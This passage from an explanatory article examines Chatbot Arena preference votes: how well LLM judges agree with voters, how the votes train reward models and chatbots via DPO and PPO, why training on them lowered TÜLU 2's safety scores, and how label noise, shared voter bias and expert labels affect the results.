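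Agreement looks lower still among today's closely matched models. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) compared ten LLM judges with English votes from the 2025 release of 140,000, using the 20 models with the most battles. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is similar to Fleiss' kappa but compares two judges, and found scores between 0.08 and 0.17. When they judged 200 English and French prompts themselves, their agreement with the original votes was only 0.2. If there are two equally common verdicts, a kappa of 0.2 means 60% agreement, compared with 50% from guessing.

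The 0.2 figure is the closest thing to a measure of human-to-human agreement on arena votes, though it comes from a small sample with a different mix of languages. It suggests that the judges disagree with voters mostly because single votes are hard to predict, for people as well as for models.

The effect on rankings is much smaller. When Lushtaku and colleagues replaced the voters in 2,000 battles with their best-tuned judge, the models' Elo ratings changed by 54 points on average. A 54-point gap gives the higher-rated model about a 58% chance of winning.

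## From 2024: training reward models and chatbots on the votes

A developer can use the votes to train a chatbot in two ways. PPO (proximal policy optimization) starts with a reward model, a language model adapted to give each answer a score. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs of answers that people voted on. Both methods discourage the chatbot from changing too much from its original version, because large changes could ruin its writing.

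### From a vote to a training signal

A vote shows which answer won but gives neither answer a score. To get scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which LMSYS also uses for its rankings. LMSYS gives each chatbot a rating, whereas a reward model gives each answer a score. Training looks for scores that make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

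Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the answer the voter chose, $y_r$ is the one the voter rejected, and $R$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability of a vote for $y_c$.

If the reward model scores Vicuna's answer 1.2 and Koala's 0.4 in the invented battle about candle wax, the difference is 0.8. Since $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, the model gives Vicuna's answer a 69% chance of winning. The visitor voted for it, so the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. A vote for Koala's answer would have produced a loss of $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$ and a gradient on the scores more than twice as large. As with Elo ratings, a surprising vote has a larger effect, even if the visitor clicked carelessly.

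DPO uses the same loss but replaces $R$ with a score calculated from the chatbot itself:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the chatbot now gives answer $y$, the denominator is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. An answer's score therefore depends on how much more likely it has become. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

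### What preparation removes

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) dropped all the ties because the loss needs a winner and a loser. It also dropped conversations with more than one turn, because the two sides diverge. That left 20,465 of the 33,000 examples, or about 62%. The remaining data contains no direct evidence that two answers were equally good or both bad.

### Training TÜLU 2 on the votes

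Ivison and colleagues started with TÜLU 2 13B, an open chatbot built on Meta's Llama 2. They used DPO to train a separate copy on each of 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of one called UltraFeedback, and scored each copy on 11 benchmarks in six categories. They then repeated the training with PPO on five of the datasets. The table shows the results for the Arena votes and two other datasets: HH-RLHF, which contains human preferences collected by Anthropic, and the better version of UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the answers.

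| | Starting model | Arena 2023, DPO | Arena 2023, PPO | Arena 2024, DPO | HH-RLHF, DPO | UltraFeedback, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | – | 20,465 | 20,465 | 34,269 | 158,530 | 60,908 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 50.7 | 45.4 | 52.8 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 67.3 | 79.4 | 58.1 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 58.5 | 55.8 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 69.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 46.0 | 50.9 |
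| Coding | 45.1 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 37.7 | 43.6 | 45.9 |
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.2 | 55.7 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| Average | 56.8 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 51.5 | 58.1 | 61.0 |

Training on the 2023 votes with DPO raised instruction following by 6.6 points, more than training on any other human-labelled or web-based dataset did. Part of that gain may reflect style, because two of the three instruction-following benchmarks rely on an LLM judge. Factuality barely changed with any of the 14 datasets, so preference training seems to teach a chatbot few new facts.

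Training on the 2023 votes gave the second-lowest average of the 14 datasets, ahead of only the 2024 votes. The whole decline was in the safety category. Without it, the average rises from 49.8 to 52.2, which puts the 2023 votes fourth, behind three synthetic datasets and ahead of every other human-labelled one.

UltraFeedback's lead has at least two possible causes. It supplied three times as many examples, and GPT-4 rated qualities such as helpfulness separately, while an Arena vote combines them all. Ivison and colleagues think the separate ratings help. They also trained TÜLU 2 on 19,948 UltraFeedback examples whose prompts came from ShareGPT. Excluding safety again, the resulting chatbot averaged 51.9, almost the same as with the Arena votes, so the votes compare well with a synthetic dataset of similar size that also used real users' prompts. But its safety score fell only to 87.5,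 compared with 67.3 for the chatbot trained on the Arena votes.

### Why safety fell

Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena volunteers "generally prefer more toxic completions". Their safety score isn't enough to confirm this, because it averages two different benchmarks. ToxiGen uses prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups, and counts the toxic replies with a classifier. XSTest contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them, and a chatbot scores well by refusing only the unsafe ones. A chatbot that never wrote anything hateful could still lose many points by helping with unsafe requests.

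The researchers do not report the two benchmarks separately for the chatbots they trained on Arena votes, but they do give the starting model's XSTest score, 85.3. Its safety average was 91.8, so it must have scored about 98.3 on ToxiGen, meaning under 2% of its replies were toxic.

These figures show how far each benchmark could have fallen after DPO training on the 2023 votes. If ToxiGen stayed the same, XSTest must have dropped to about 36, the score a chatbot would get by refusing 22% of the unsafe requests and none of the safe ones. If XSTest stayed the same, about half of the replies on ToxiGen must have been toxic. The published average is consistent with either extreme or anything in between.

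Later votes offer better evidence that refusals are a large part of the problem. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied the releases of 100,000 and 140,000 votes, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that can pick out recurring patterns, to find typical differences between paired answers. They had a language model describe each difference in words, then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of winning against one of the same length.

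Refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect found. In the pairs where this difference was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

Answers that avoided sexual content were 14 points less likely to win, and this effect remained when Movva and colleagues removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. So dislike of refusals doesn't fully explain the effect, and some voters seem to want content that a developer might forbid. But ToxiGen measures hateful text rather than sexual role-play, and the analysis shows only correlations.

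The people who labelled HH-RLHF had the opposite preference. Answers that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win in that dataset, and TÜLU 2's safety score rose slightly after the model was trained on it.

Training on the Arena votes can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, because voters dislike refusals and LMSYS left many offensive conversations in the dataset. LMSYS warned developers to filter the data before training, but Ivison and colleagues list no filter for toxic content. When a visitor preferred a model that complied with a harmful request to one that refused, DPO training on that vote made refusals less likely.

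The most plausible explanation is therefore that TÜLU 2 learned to refuse less often. It may also have learned to write more toxic text, but the published scores don't show that. Researchers could check by reporting the ToxiGen and XSTest scores separately and repeating the training without the harmful requests.

Movva and colleagues instead reversed up to 1,000 of the votes that most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its overall performance did not suffer. This is an easy fix for a developer who wants a safer chatbot, although the altered votes no longer record what people chose.

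### Why PPO did less damage

Training on the 2023 votes with PPO lowered the chatbot's safety score by 12.4 points, about half as much as with DPO. According to the *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 PPO 13B*, the developers of the PPO version trained a 13B reward model on the votes and reused the Arena prompts to train the chatbot.

On the other four datasets that Ivison and colleagues used to compare PPO and DPO, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other, so PPO is not safer in general. One possible reason, which they did not test, for the difference on the Arena votes is that PPO can reward only answers that the chatbot writes itself. TÜLU 2 rarely wrote anything harmful at first, so the reward model had few harmful answers to reward. DPO, however, trained TÜLU 2 directly on other models' harmful answers.

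A separate reward model also works better on unfamiliar material. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary reward models with the scores that DPO calculates from the chatbot's own probabilities. They trained three language models on each of three datasets, one of them from Chatbot Arena, and measured how often each method scored the preferred answer higher.

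On new pairs from the same dataset, the methods were about equally accurate, with the separate reward model ahead in 52% of the comparisons. On pairs from other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90%, and DPO's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at worst. These results combine all three training sets, so they don't show how large the gap is for Arena votes alone. They still favour a separate reward model for using old votes to score newer chatbots' answers.

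Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one reward model. Ivison and colleagues built such a mixture from about 260,000 examples, choosing mainly datasets that had done well in their DPO tests, and left out the Arena votes. The votes could have conflicted with HH-RLHF, which was in the mixture. Movva and colleagues warn that datasets with opposite preferences may cancel each other out or affect a chatbot in unexpected ways.

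### Random noise and shared bias

Label noise is the other main criticism of the votes, but its effect on training is different. Suppose a share $q$ of attentive voters would prefer answer A, and a share $p$ of all votes then switches to the other answer at random. Answer A keeps $q(1-p)$ of the votes and gains $(1-q)p$, so its recorded share is:

$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q(1-2p) + p$$

If $q$ is 0.8 and $p$ is 0.2, the recorded share is 0.68. Answer A is still the favourite, but by less, and that would change only if more than half of the votes switched. The difference in scores that best fits the votes shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, and a developer would need nearly three times as many votes to detect the preference equally reliably. Switching even 20% of the votes takes a lot of noise. A random click picks the right answer half the time, so 40% of voters would have to click at random.

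Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested this by reversing preference labels before training reward models. They used four preference datasets, including LMSYS's 2024 release of 55,000 votes with ties removed, and four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy held up until they had reversed 30% to 40% of the labels. With 30% reversed, the reward models trained on LMSYS votes kept 92.4% to 95.4% of their best accuracy.

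Those percentages make the loss look smaller than it was, because guessing already scores 50%. If a reward model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 95% of that would leave it at 66.5%. It would have lost 3.5 of the 20 points by which it beat guessing, though it would have kept most of what it had learned.

As the noise increased, the reward models' predictions moved towards 50%, as the formula suggests. Shen and colleagues did not train chatbots with these reward models. They also added noise to votes that already contained some, so their results don't show how noisy the original votes were.

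Real bad-faith votes may be less random than the ones in this experiment. Driss and colleagues added 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the site. These made reward models worse, especially when there were few genuine votes.

Collecting more votes doesn't cancel out a bias that most voters share. If 80% of them prefer a harmful answer to a refusal, a reward model trained on more votes only learns that preference more precisely. This seems to have happened to the reward model that Movva and colleagues trained before reversing any votes. It scored 8.9% on the safety questions, whereas training on purely random votes would have left it near the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers.

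The same bias affects rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated Elo ratings with the reversed votes, the ratings of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A chatbot can therefore lose many rating points by refusing harmful requests, even though its developer intended those refusals.

### Human, LLM and expert labels

Replacing the voters with an LLM judge would not necessarily improve the training data. Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose the better answer in each of their 155,577 later Arena battles, and it agreed with the voter 68.1% of the time. They then trained small reward models on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 of Gemini's choices, and on both together, and tested the models on other Arena votes about difficult, specialised questions.

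The human votes alone gave the best result, even though there were fewer than half as many of them. Gemini's choices alone did poorly, and the combination came in between. But the test favoured the human votes because ordinary Arena visitors had also supplied the test answers, so a reward model could do well partly by learning their habits.

The researchers got better results by giving each training example its own weight. They calculated how changing the weights would affect the reward model's errors on a small set of trusted examples, then adjusted the weights to reduce those errors. With this method, training on human and LLM labels together worked better than training on the human votes alone.

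A second test, covering mathematics, science and coding, used labels from outside the Arena. These came from people with relevant qualifications or work experience, or from checks of whether an answer was correct. After ordinary training on all 155,577 human votes, the reward model's average loss on this test was 0.663. A model that always gave both answers a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.693, so the reward model had learned little from the votes about which technical answers were labelled better.

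The test also had different questions and a different labelling process, so this result doesn't prove that the voters were bad at judging technical answers. When Driss and colleagues used 6,796 separate examples with expert or verified labels to set the weights, the loss fell to 0.557. The votes evidently contained useful information about technical answers that ordinary training had not used well.
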